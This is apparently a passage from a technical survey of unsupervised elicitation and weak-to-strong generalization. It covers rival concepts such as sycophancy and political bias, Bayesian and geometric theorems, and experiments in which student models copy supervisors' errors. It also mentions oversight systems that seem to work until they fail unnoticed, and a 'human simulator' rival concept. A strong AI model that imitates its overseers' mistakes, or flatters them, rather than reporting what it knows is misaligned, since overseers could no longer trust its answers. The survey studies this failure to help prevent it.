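No real dataset has "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of every prompt, so Canavan and colleagues built tests around problems that models are known to have, such as sycophancy and political bias. They tried a wide range of methods on Llama 3.1 base models. Some of these methods learned from easier questions, which were comparisons between two numbers.

In the first test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. For each problem, the researchers added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

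- **Sycophancy:** the prompt says "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and gives that solution's answer.
- **Punctuation:** the solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods.
- **Tense:** the solution is in the past or future tense.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion, but stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy with the changed punctuation and within 2 with the changed tense. None of the three features helped in finding the right answer, so the different losses suggest that the professor's opinion is much more salient to the model than the other two.

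The researchers then used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for factual accuracy and for political leaning. The two sets of labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better. One of these methods was a probe that had learned truth from comparisons between numbers and had never been trained on a political statement.

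Some of this may happen because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A model with 8 billion parameters can often tell a politician's leaning from the wording, but it may not know whether a claim about a state budget is true. If so, the test partly measures whether the model has that knowledge. This explanation works less well for online comments, where everything the model needs is in the text. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

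Salient features also interfered when the researchers had not added them. One dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Unsupervised methods did poorly on it even when half the training examples were malicious. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to features such as answer length. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 AUROC. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

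### Confident answers to questions without one

The test that mixed math solutions with political opinions, mentioned earlier, measured whether a method's scores reveal that it has found nothing to elicit. Canavan and colleagues defined relative confidence as

½Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for math solutions and X is an equal mixture of the math and political scores. If all the political opinions score exactly halfway between right and wrong solutions, the ratio is 1. If the political scores are spread out just like the math scores, it is 0.5. If the method puts all the math at one end of the scale and all the politics at the other, it falls toward 0.

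Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, but none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS learned mainly to tell math from politics. The method that reuses the model's own answers as examples had math scores that looked good, but according to Canavan and colleagues, it classified all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and the sharp difference between math and politics made it easy to learn the wrong thing. But a dataset of research questions could easily mix questions that the model can answer with ones that nobody can.

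### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped two changes would help. One was to combine many probes, on the theory that at least one of them would track truth. Some of these ensembles weighted each probe by its performance on easy questions with known answers. The other was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss for the hard questions and true labels for the easy ones, so that the easy labels might rule out concepts unrelated to the task.

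Both methods helped on some tests, but no method did well on all of them. Ensembles made from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided relying on politics in the PolitiFact test, but they relied on toxicity in the online comments.

The study included no finetuning, so its results apply to weak-to-strong students only by analogy. The professor's opinion was right half the time, so labels from a weak supervisor who did better than chance would have counted against it, and the study's tests were harder without them. But the tests were also easier in one way, because in weak-to-strong training a competing concept can agree with the supervisor's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the question, as described earlier, the student recovered almost none of the performance gap. The same could happen with political claims if the people labeling them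 tend to believe their own side.

### Salience compared with a rival

If the danger comes from competing concepts, it makes sense to measure a concept's salience relative to theirs. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why finetuned models often rely on a crude feature when they also represent a better one. They proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easily a probe can extract each one after pretraining, and on how much evidence in the finetuning data distinguishes the two.

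Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this on GPT-2. They rewarded it for continuing a movie review positively when the prompt had a certain target feature, and negatively when it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt. A rival feature, the word "review" before the rating, usually appeared in the same prompts. They compared the two features using description lengths:

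relative extractability = MDL(rival) / MDL(target)

A high ratio means the target is easier to extract than the rival. When the features always appeared together in training, a higher ratio made the model more likely to rely on the target once they appeared separately.

The researchers then added training prompts that had the rival without the target. The model needed none of these counterexamples for the easiest target. In other tasks, it stopped following the rival only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% or even 50% of the training data. It needed more of them when the target was harder to extract. Even then, the model often failed on prompts that had the target without the rival, because it had learned that the rival was unreliable but not what to use instead.

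The experiments used small models with one rival concept at a time, and the researchers left out runs in which training had plainly failed. Still, the result gives a more useful idea of salience than any measure of a single concept, because whether a concept is salient enough may depend on how hard it is to reach compared with its rivals. The number of good labels a weak supervisor needs would then depend on the strongest rival in the data.

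A network can rely on a feature that is easier to extract even when another feature predicts the answer better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well a feature predicts the answer separately from how available it is to the network. The bias toward available features was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it grew with depth. If this also holds for finetuning, a model whose whole network is finetuned might rely on a more available concept even when a linear probe can find the intended one.

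### Why nobody may notice

Developers could make up for low salience with more labels or a better prompt if they knew it was the problem, but Canavan and colleagues warn that they may not know. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody has the right answers. In those cases, a method that has found the wrong concept looks much like one that has found the right one, because its labels are still consistent and its scores confident. They give the example of a system for detecting AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Such a system might appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

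Testing on questions with known answers can miss cases where a model has learned the wrong concept. The CCS probes that had learned Alice's bias did well on every topic except companies. If companies had been the topic that people couldn't check, the test results would not have revealed the problem. Weak-to-strong training also lets developers measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor, but a disagreement could mean either that the student is applying the intended concept more accurately or that it is applying a different one.

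Researchers can add a rival feature to the data and check whether a method picks it out instead of the intended concept, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend. They can also reword the prompt. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate. The wording shouldn't have mattered if the methods had been tracking what the model knew. Both checks can expose a bad method, but adding a rival tests only for features researchers have already thought of, and Canavan and colleagues point out that a real dataset may contain salient features that people can't detect.

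## How flawed labels could select the right concept

The supervisor's own judgment fits the weak labels better than any other alternative to the intended concept, because it matches even the wrong labels. If the third premise is true and the labels select the intended concept, something must prevent them from selecting the supervisor's judgment instead.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. After every observation, it shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. In the long run, the hypothesis that predicts best ends up with nearly all the probability, however small its prior, as long as it was above zero. A student able to model its supervisor has "the label is whatever the supervisor would say" among its hypotheses, so with enough labels it should end up copying the supervisor.

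As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of the labels are correct and the student is weighing two hypotheses. Under "truth plus random error", each label has an 80% chance of being correct, and nothing predicts which ones are wrong. Under "what the supervisor says", the student predicts the supervisor's labels with 95% accuracy. A hypothesis that gave a label probability p pays a cost of −ln p, measured in nats. The average costs per label are:

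- truth plus random error: −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.500
- what the supervisor says: −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199

Imitation gains about 0.302 nats per label, which comes to about 30 nats over 100 labels and 302 over 1,000. A 30-nat lead multiplies the odds by more than 10 trillion, so truth has to start out at least that much more probable than imitation to survive the first 100 labels. In general, after n labels,

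ln(odds of truth over imitation) = H − n·g

where H is truth's head start in the prior and g is what imitation gains per label.

One way to make salience precise is to measure the head start H, the intended concept's advantage over a particular rival before training begins. If H = 100 nats and the rival gains an average of g = 0.302 nats per label, the intended concept stays ahead for about 331 labels. After that, further labels from the same supervisor tend to increase the rival's lead.

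The gain g depends on how predictable the supervisor's errors are. If the student could predict only 82% of the labels, g would fall to 0.029, and the same head start would last for about 3,400 labels. If the errors were completely random, imitation would bring no gain. A more capable student may have a larger H because it represents the task better, but also a larger g because it predicts the supervisor's errors better. On this argument alone, either effect could be larger.

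Giving each label less weight only delays the problem. If each label counted a tenth as much, training would favor truth for ten times as many labels, but would eventually stop favoring it. Developers would have to limit the total weight of all the labels, for instance by stopping training early.

Unlike an ideal Bayesian learner, a finetuned student network learns through a limited number of small changes to its weights. It may have no easy way to compute a particular supervisor's mistakes, even if it is much more capable overall. Theorems on weak-to-strong generalization differ mainly in what they assume keeps the student from imitating those mistakes.

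### Errors the student cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that is unable to express some of its supervisor's errors. They treat the pretrained network as a fixed representation that turns each input into a list of features. Finetuning then chooses a function of those features from some set. The task is to predict a number, and the error is the average squared difference. Under their assumptions,

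student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the student still differs from the labels by 16 after training, the student's error is at most 9.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points as the error between them. In a simple example, the student can reach only the points on the horizontal axis, the true function is at (5, 0) and the supervisor is at (2, 4). The supervisor's error is 3² + 4² = 25. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor, which is (2, 0), so the misfit between student and supervisor is 4² = 16. The student's remaining error is 3² = 9. The student copies the horizontal part of the supervisor's error in full but drops the vertical part because it can't express it.

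The argument works for any convex set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. Convexity ensures that the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex set, so the theorem covers a student that trains only its last layer. Burns and colleagues usually finetuned the whole model, and the functions a network can reach when all its weights change generally don't form a convex set.

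The theorem also assumes that the true function is in the student's set, which is a version of the first premise. Without this assumption, disagreement with the supervisor can be a bad sign. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models in a simulation, so that the one with the better representation taught the other, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. With much less pretraining data, an 8-layer network learned a worse representation than a 2-layer one, and the smaller network became the better student.

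A student flexible enough to fit every label has a misfit of zero, and the theorem then guarantees only that the student is no worse than its supervisor. The Bayesian objection describes this case. A more expressive student is more likely to be able to represent the true function, but also the supervisor's errors.

The guarantee has extra error terms when labels are limited or the student can only approximate the truth. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. These terms matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained students on labels from supervisors of eight sizes, using a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats. Every student's error was larger than its supervisor's error minus the misfit (1.07 against 0.90 in one case). The student with the smallest value of supervisor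 error minus misfit was still the best, but calculating that value requires the supervisor's true error, which nobody would know for a task beyond human judgment.

Classification tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct, usually use cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. It also weakens the convexity assumption by averaging k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

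### Correcting labels from their neighbors

A student may not fit a wrong label even when it could, because doing so would mean getting similar examples wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) build a theory on this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label.

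A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce the rule perfectly without learning anything else. Copying the rule's errors is harder for a student that works from the meaning of the text. For example, the rule labels a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time" positive, but many rewordings, such as "a horrible waste of time", get the correct label. If the student gives the same answer to reviews that mean the same thing, it can't copy the wrong label without also mislabeling those rewordings.

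Lang and colleagues call two inputs neighbors if they are similar in some chosen sense, in this case if one paraphrases the other. Their theorem requires three things: within each class the supervisor is wrong less than half the time, the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, and sets of correctly labeled examples have enough mislabeled neighbors. The number c measures how far this last property, called expansion, holds. For a student that always treats neighbors alike,

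student's error ≤ disagreement with labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of labels that are wrong. With c = 0, the bound just adds the two kinds of error together. A large c can bring it below α, in which case the student must be more accurate than its supervisor.

They tested this with a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers reflecting their meaning. For negative reviews, 11% of the labels were wrong, c was about 0.85, and the student disagreed with 12% of the labels. The formula gives a maximum error of 9%, and a tighter version gives 5%. The student's actual error was 4% in the worst of five runs.

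For positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong and c was only about 0.50. The tighter bound on the student's error was 37%, so the theory did not predict an improvement, and there was none. The student's error reached 35% in the worst run. The theory is more convincing because it also predicts where the method fails, but this was a single small task and the researchers had to estimate c with a heuristic search.

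The same reasoning covers reviews that the rule can't label at all. Suppose a student is wrong about a share x of reviews, and equally often wrong whether or not the label is correct. It disagrees with the labels when exactly one of the two is wrong, so its disagreement is

e = x(1 − α) + (1 − x)α, which gives x = (e − α)/(1 − 2α)

With 20% of the labels wrong and 25% disagreement, the student is wrong about 8% of the time. The theorem for unlabeled examples reduces to this formula in the ideal case, where every unlabeled example has the right mix of correctly and incorrectly labeled neighbors. In the experiment, the worst error rates were 16% on unlabeled negative reviews and 29% on unlabeled positive ones, much better than guessing. Human supervisors could therefore skip labeling the questions they can't judge, if those questions have enough neighbors among the ones they can judge.

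This protection depends on the supervisor's errors being scattered. Alice, the biased character in the earlier probing experiments, consistently misclassified texts about companies. Rewording such a text doesn't change its subject, so its neighbors are mislabeled too and can't correct the error. Human errors often cluster like this, and the next section covers experiments on how much that matters.

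The protection could also weaken as students improve. A more capable model might learn that two particular words determine the labels, and then predict the rule's answer to each paraphrase while still representing the paraphrases as having the same meaning. The theorem would not rule this out, because the model would no longer be treating neighbors alike.

### Labels that only point to a concept

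Both analyses give conditions under which plain finetuning works. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about plain finetuning and propose an alternative. They model the strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, each corresponding to a different way of answering a question. In this framework, the weak supervisor applies the intended concept, but poorly.

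The running example is a pirate persona. When told to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B replied in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should pick up the style and ignore the mistake.

In a simplified version where each concept is a linear function, they prove a lower limit on the error of plain finetuning. Leaving out a further term that can only raise it, the limit is

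error ≥ (1/(1 + η))²·B_weak + (η/(1 + η))²·B_strong

B_weak is the supervisor's squared bias, B_strong is the strong model's squared bias before finetuning, and η is how strongly training pulls the student back toward its original behavior. The student takes on all of the supervisor's bias when η = 0 and hardly changes when η is very large. If both squared biases are 0.4, this limit reaches its minimum of 0.2 at η = 1.

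This agrees with Charikar and colleagues' theorem. Here the student can express any linear function, including the supervisor's, so its misfit would be zero without the pull toward its original behavior. This also agrees with the Bayesian example about random errors. If the supervisor's mistakes are only noise, plain finetuning with η = 0 has no bias, and the student just needs more labels.

Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels before training on them. Developers put some weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the remaining questions, and then finetune it on its own answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo named Paul Newman in pirate style when prompted with examples of Falcon's pirate-style answers.

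For each unintended concept k, the error in their guarantee includes a term proportional to

(α_k/α_intended)·e^(−nρ)

where the α's are the concepts' shares of the original mixture, n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ is larger for better supervisors. The ratio of shares is the rival's head start, so salience appears here in much the same form as in the Bayesian example. If a rival starts out 1,000 times as common as the intended concept and ρ is 0.1, about 115 examples bring the term down to 0.01.

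More weak labels eventually hurt in the Bayesian example, but they help in this model because its mixture has no concept for imitating the supervisor. The researchers assume that the supervisor's answers are uncorrelated with every concept except the intended one. But a model trained on a lot of human writing may well have learned to write as a badly informed pirate, and that concept would fit Falcon's answers better than the concept of a knowledgeable pirate would. The human simulator, which a later section discusses, is the same kind of rival concept.

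In the experiments, GPT-4o scored the students' answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy and on style, which meant talking like a pirate. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, a GPT-4o mini student trained on refined labels scored 7.3 for accuracy and 8.0 for style on TruthfulQA questions. Training through an intermediate model, one of Burns and colleagues' methods, gave 3.8 for accuracy and 8.4 for style, so the student learned the style but also many of the supervisor's mistakes. Adding the strong model's own answers to the training data, as a substitute for Burns and colleagues' confidence term, gave 7.9 for accuracy and 2.4 for style, so the student stayed accurate but hardly learned the style.

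On math problems, training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak answers often made it much worse than it was before finetuning, while training it on refined labels improved it. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the original strong model, without finetuning. PGR does not include that comparison, so a student can have a positive PGR and still be less capable than it was before training.

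### What refinement leaves behind

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) examines the limits of refinement in a more general version of the same model. The strong model has no information about how the supervisor is biased. With a fixed number of examples in the prompt, it also keeps some probability on the wrong concepts. If it inferred the pirate concept nine times out of ten, a tenth of the refined labels would be in an ordinary voice, and refining more questions in the same way would not change that share.

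One proposed, idealized procedure avoids this error. It estimates the separate concepts in the strong model's answers and, independently, those in the supervisor's answers. It then matches the two sets and weights the strong model's version of each concept by its proportion in the supervisor's answers. In this ideal case of weak-to-strong training, the weak labels determine only which concepts to use and how often, and the strong model supplies all the content.

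The guarantee requires the supervisor's version of each concept to be closer to the strong model's version of that concept than to any other. This assumes much of the third premise. The researchers say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tested a simple version on the pirate task by sorting GPT-4o mini's answers into clusters and finetuning the model on the cluster closest to the weak labels. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy. However, the test assumed that the strong model already produced the desired persona some of the time, and a model may not already produce the answers people most want to elicit.

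### Learning a feature that pretraining has narrowed down

All these theories assume that the student starts with the concept, or with features that contain it. Pretraining might instead give the student only partial information about the concept. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models this case with a reward function that sums several tasks, each of which depends on a single direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed the target direction to a subspace but hasn't identified the direction within it.

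Training on a weak model's outputs provably finds the true direction in a number of steps that grows as s^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, where s is the dimension of the subspace. The number of steps does not depend on d, the dimension of the whole space. In a simulation with s = 128 and d = 1,024, the target neurons that began with enough alignment and suitable signs had an alignment of about 0.95 with the true direction after 10,000 steps, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary finetuning on true rewards had not converged after 20 million steps.

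Much of that difference in speed comes from the choice of inputs rather than from the weak labels. The weak-to-strong student trained mostly on inputs from the relevant subspace, while ordinary finetuning used inputs from every direction. The weak-to-strong method also transformed the supervisor's outputs to make the direction easier to detect.

The result also doesn't show that the student corrects the weak model's errors on the target task. The weak model must already point almost exactly in the right direction, and the student's accuracy is guaranteed only up to the weak model's own error. The student surpasses the weak model by keeping the features it learned for other tasks, which the specialized weak model never had. In the simulation, ordinary finetuning pulled those features toward the target direction and destroyed them. Awano and Suzuki analyze only the network's first layer, so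 they leave open whether the student would still make good use of the features it keeps.

In their model, the labels partly elicit a concept and partly teach it. The student has no complete concept for the labels to select, but it needs to learn far less from them than a student starting from nothing would. For the first premise, this suggests that a partial concept may be enough if the labels are good enough to complete it.

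*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives pretraining a different role, as a starting point close to the right answer. The task it studies also depends on one direction. A randomly chosen direction in d dimensions has a correlation of about 1/√d with the target, or about 0.01 when d is 10,000. Adapting an earlier result, the paper shows that for hard enough tasks, a student starting from such a direction learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if every label is correct.

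They represent pretraining by PCA on the inputs. If the main direction it finds is close enough to the target, the student starts in a region where the pull toward the truth outweighs the supervisor's bias. Its error then falls toward a floor of

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ sets the size of the training steps, G bounds the noise in them, μ is the strength of the pull toward the truth and φ is the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but the second remains, and doubling the bias quadruples it. In simulations, well-initialized students quickly overtook the supervisor and leveled off. With further training, they drifted back toward the supervisor's level of error, much as the Bayesian objection would predict.

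For three common types of network unit, the proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, but in simulations the method worked from as far away as about 50 degrees.

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. For each version, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen model to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless, using labels from a supervisor model with about a billion parameters. The earliest versions, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Later versions overtook their supervisors and then leveled off.

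Students did better when a linear probe trained on true labels could read the concept more accurately from the same version of the model. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. One would expect a close relationship, because the students were also linear classifiers on the same activations and differed from the probe mainly in the labels they trained on. The result therefore offers only limited support for the latent-concept explanation. The support would be stronger if probe accuracy also predicted the success of students whose whole network was finetuned.

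### Outperforming a teacher without pretraining

Yao and colleagues call pretraining "fundamentally necessary", but they acknowledge that other work has found weak-to-strong generalization without it and limit their main claim to language models. The clearest exception is a 2025 result by Medvedev and others on random-feature networks. In these two-layer networks, the first layer's random weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the second layer. The student has many more random features than the teacher. Neither is pretrained, so the student can't have a latent concept of the task, yet it can still outperform the teacher after training only on the teacher's labels.

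The student's error can be much smaller than the teacher's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that it can scale as the square of the teacher's error, the limit Medvedev and others had derived. Under that scaling, reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth.

Awano and Suzuki say the 2025 result also helps explain why students need to stop training early. A network learns some patterns in its labels sooner than others. If the task consists mostly of patterns learned quickly and the teacher's errors mostly of patterns learned slowly, a student that stops in time will have learned more of the task than of the errors. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the truth's head start comes from the network's design rather than from pretraining.

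A high PGR shows that, for this student and this amount of training, the supervisor's errors were harder to learn than the task. As with the linear regression students described earlier, outperforming the supervisor therefore doesn't prove that the student had a latent concept of the task.

To test whether pretraining is responsible, researchers need to vary it while holding the architecture and the labels fixed. Yao and colleagues' saved versions come close to this. The earliest versions failed, which is better evidence that pretraining matters than a high PGR from a finished model would be. But pretraining might have given the later versions either a concept of harmlessness or only a richer set of features that made the truth easier to express than the supervisor's mistakes. The difference would matter on new kinds of questions, where a student without the concept might stop doing the intended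 task.

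## Evidence that strong models copy their supervisors' errors

The Bayesian objection predicts that a student will learn the task first and its supervisor's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly in their reward-modeling experiments.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels usually rose throughout training. When it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. These larger students were getting better at predicting how the supervisor would label new examples. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes examples it has seen several times, can't explain the decline because the students saw each example only once.

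To measure how much accuracy students lost by learning their supervisors' errors, the researchers compared each final student with the same student at its most accurate point in training, which they could identify only with the true labels. Stopping at that point typically raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling, and raised it by 15 points on the language tasks. Developers without true labels could stop when the student best matches held-out weak labels, but on the language tasks this still left the PGR 10 points below its best. Held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so they don't reliably show when a student has begun to learn those mistakes.

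Overfitting is therefore only a small part of the problem in reward modeling, where perfect timing would still have left most of the gap.

### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that never made a mistake would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. In all three settings, students trained with ordinary finetuning agreed with their supervisors more than this, often by a noticeable margin, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors.

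For a yes-or-no task, the share of questions that both get wrong is

(agreement + 1 − student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / 2

In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60% and the student scores 72%. If they agree on 80% of questions, both are wrong on 24%. The supervisor is wrong on 40%, so the student repeats three-fifths of the supervisor's errors, even with a fairly good PGR of 0.6. Some of these shared errors may not be copies, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

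In one result that points the other way, larger students repeated their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. They cite two earlier studies that also found it surprisingly hard to train networks to match other networks' predictions.

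This is compatible with the falling accuracy curves, since a much larger student can reach a higher peak and then has more accuracy to lose. It also fits the disappointing chess results, in which larger students agreed with their supervisors less but still recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. A chess student can replace one bad move with another, whereas a student that rejects a wrong label in a yes-or-no task must be right.

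### The same accuracy with different errors

A small model's errors may be hard to copy, in which case other kinds of error might be easier. Burns and colleagues tested this by varying the kind of error while holding label accuracy fixed.

The first of these experiments used linear probes trained on one model's activations for the SciQ science questions. The supervisor's probe used only some of the numbers in each activation. The student's probe used those and others, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. Students did little better than their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The students' better representation of the task hardly helped them, as one would expect from the theorem of Charikar and colleagues when a student can express all of its supervisor's errors.

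The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping true labels at random. The students became much more accurate than these labels, because there was no pattern in the errors to learn. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

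The second experiment used finetuning and several language datasets. For each dataset, the researchers flipped true labels until they were exactly as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. They flipped the labels of:

- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the questions that this model got right most confidently

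PGR varied enormously depending on which errors the labels contained. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak supervisor's errors, they often improved and then declined. When the errors fell on the longest questions, they declined much sooner. A network can easily learn the rule "reverse the answer if the question is long", even though a question's length is unrelated to whether its answer is correct.

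Including the supervisor's label in every question, as described earlier, removed almost all of the gain. The extra training term that rewards confidence still produced real gains on several tasks, even though its average performance gap recovered (PGR) was low.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will perform. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students that learn linearly. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. They also show that no amount of unlabeled data is generally enough to tell which supervisors a student should learn from, so developers need at least a few true labels.

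The 2025 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* trains a student on several weak supervisors at once and adjusts the weight given to each. It reports that the student usually gives the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one it is. This is encouraging, but the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the one whose errors harm the student least.

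### Training a student to trust itself

The extra training term, which Burns and colleagues call the auxiliary confidence loss, is their main attempt to stop students from copying errors. For a yes-or-no question, it changes the loss to

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when f matches its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

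This is the same as training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α)·w + α·f̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans toward "yes", so that f̂ = 1. At the start of training the target is 0.3, which pulls the student toward "no". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Even a supervisor that was certain of "no" would only lower it to 0.75. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, no single weak label can make the target favor the opposite of the student's answer.

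The student thus has a short time to learn from the weak labels what the task is, then trains mostly on its own predictions. The method assumes that by then those predictions are about the intended task and mostly correct. If the student has already begun to imitate its supervisor, or has learned some other concept, the confidence loss will reinforce that too.

It also assumes that the developers know roughly how many answers should be "yes". In each batch, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half the student's answers counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. This made little difference on most datasets but improved the results significantly on a few. The balancing is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so the method doesn't extend easily to writing text or code.

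With this method, students recovered almost the whole gap on many of the language datasets, and the median PGR was nearly 80%, as reported earlier. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few cases, the student matched the true answers more closely than the labels it had trained on. Overfitting also decreased. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 for ordinary finetuning.

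The gains were less consistent elsewhere. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also helped little, or did harm, when student and supervisor were close in size and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. A student that relies on its own predictions may also fail to learn what its supervisor got right, like the student in the pirate experiments that stayed accurate but hardly learned the style.

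Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to discourage copying, including stronger regularization, a loss designed for noisy labels, and adding random noise to the labels. None helped significantly. They also had the student rephrase each question and penalized it for changing its answer, which is close to the idea that similar examples can correct each other's labels, but this didn't improve results on the datasets they tried. They didn't tune these methods carefully, so the failures are only weak evidence against them.

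Later work tries to use weak labels more selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) checks whether the strong model already knows the answer before using a weak label. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when to trust the weak teacher. According to that paper, when new questions differ from the training questions, confidently wrong labels can completely destabilize the strong model's learning.

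### An automated search for better methods

In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, described in the first section, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents searched for such methods and reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. The search cost about $18,000. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had 4 billion.

Several of the agents' methods work by estimating which weak labels are wrong. One, with a PGR of 0.78, does so with Bayes' rule:

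odds that reply A is better = student's prior odds × P(label | A better) / P(label | B better)

Suppose the student, before any finetuning, gives A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on questions like this one, the odds for A are 4 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7 to 1, so the method still favors A, with a probability of 73%. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, that probability falls to 31%. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability without true labels, from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees.

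Another method, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps a weak label if examples with similar activations share it and a probe on the activations can predict it. This removes scattered errors, much as in the theory of Lang and colleagues, but errors that follow a pattern would pass both tests. The method's success suggests that the small supervisor's errors on this dataset were mostly scattered, but people's errors may not be.

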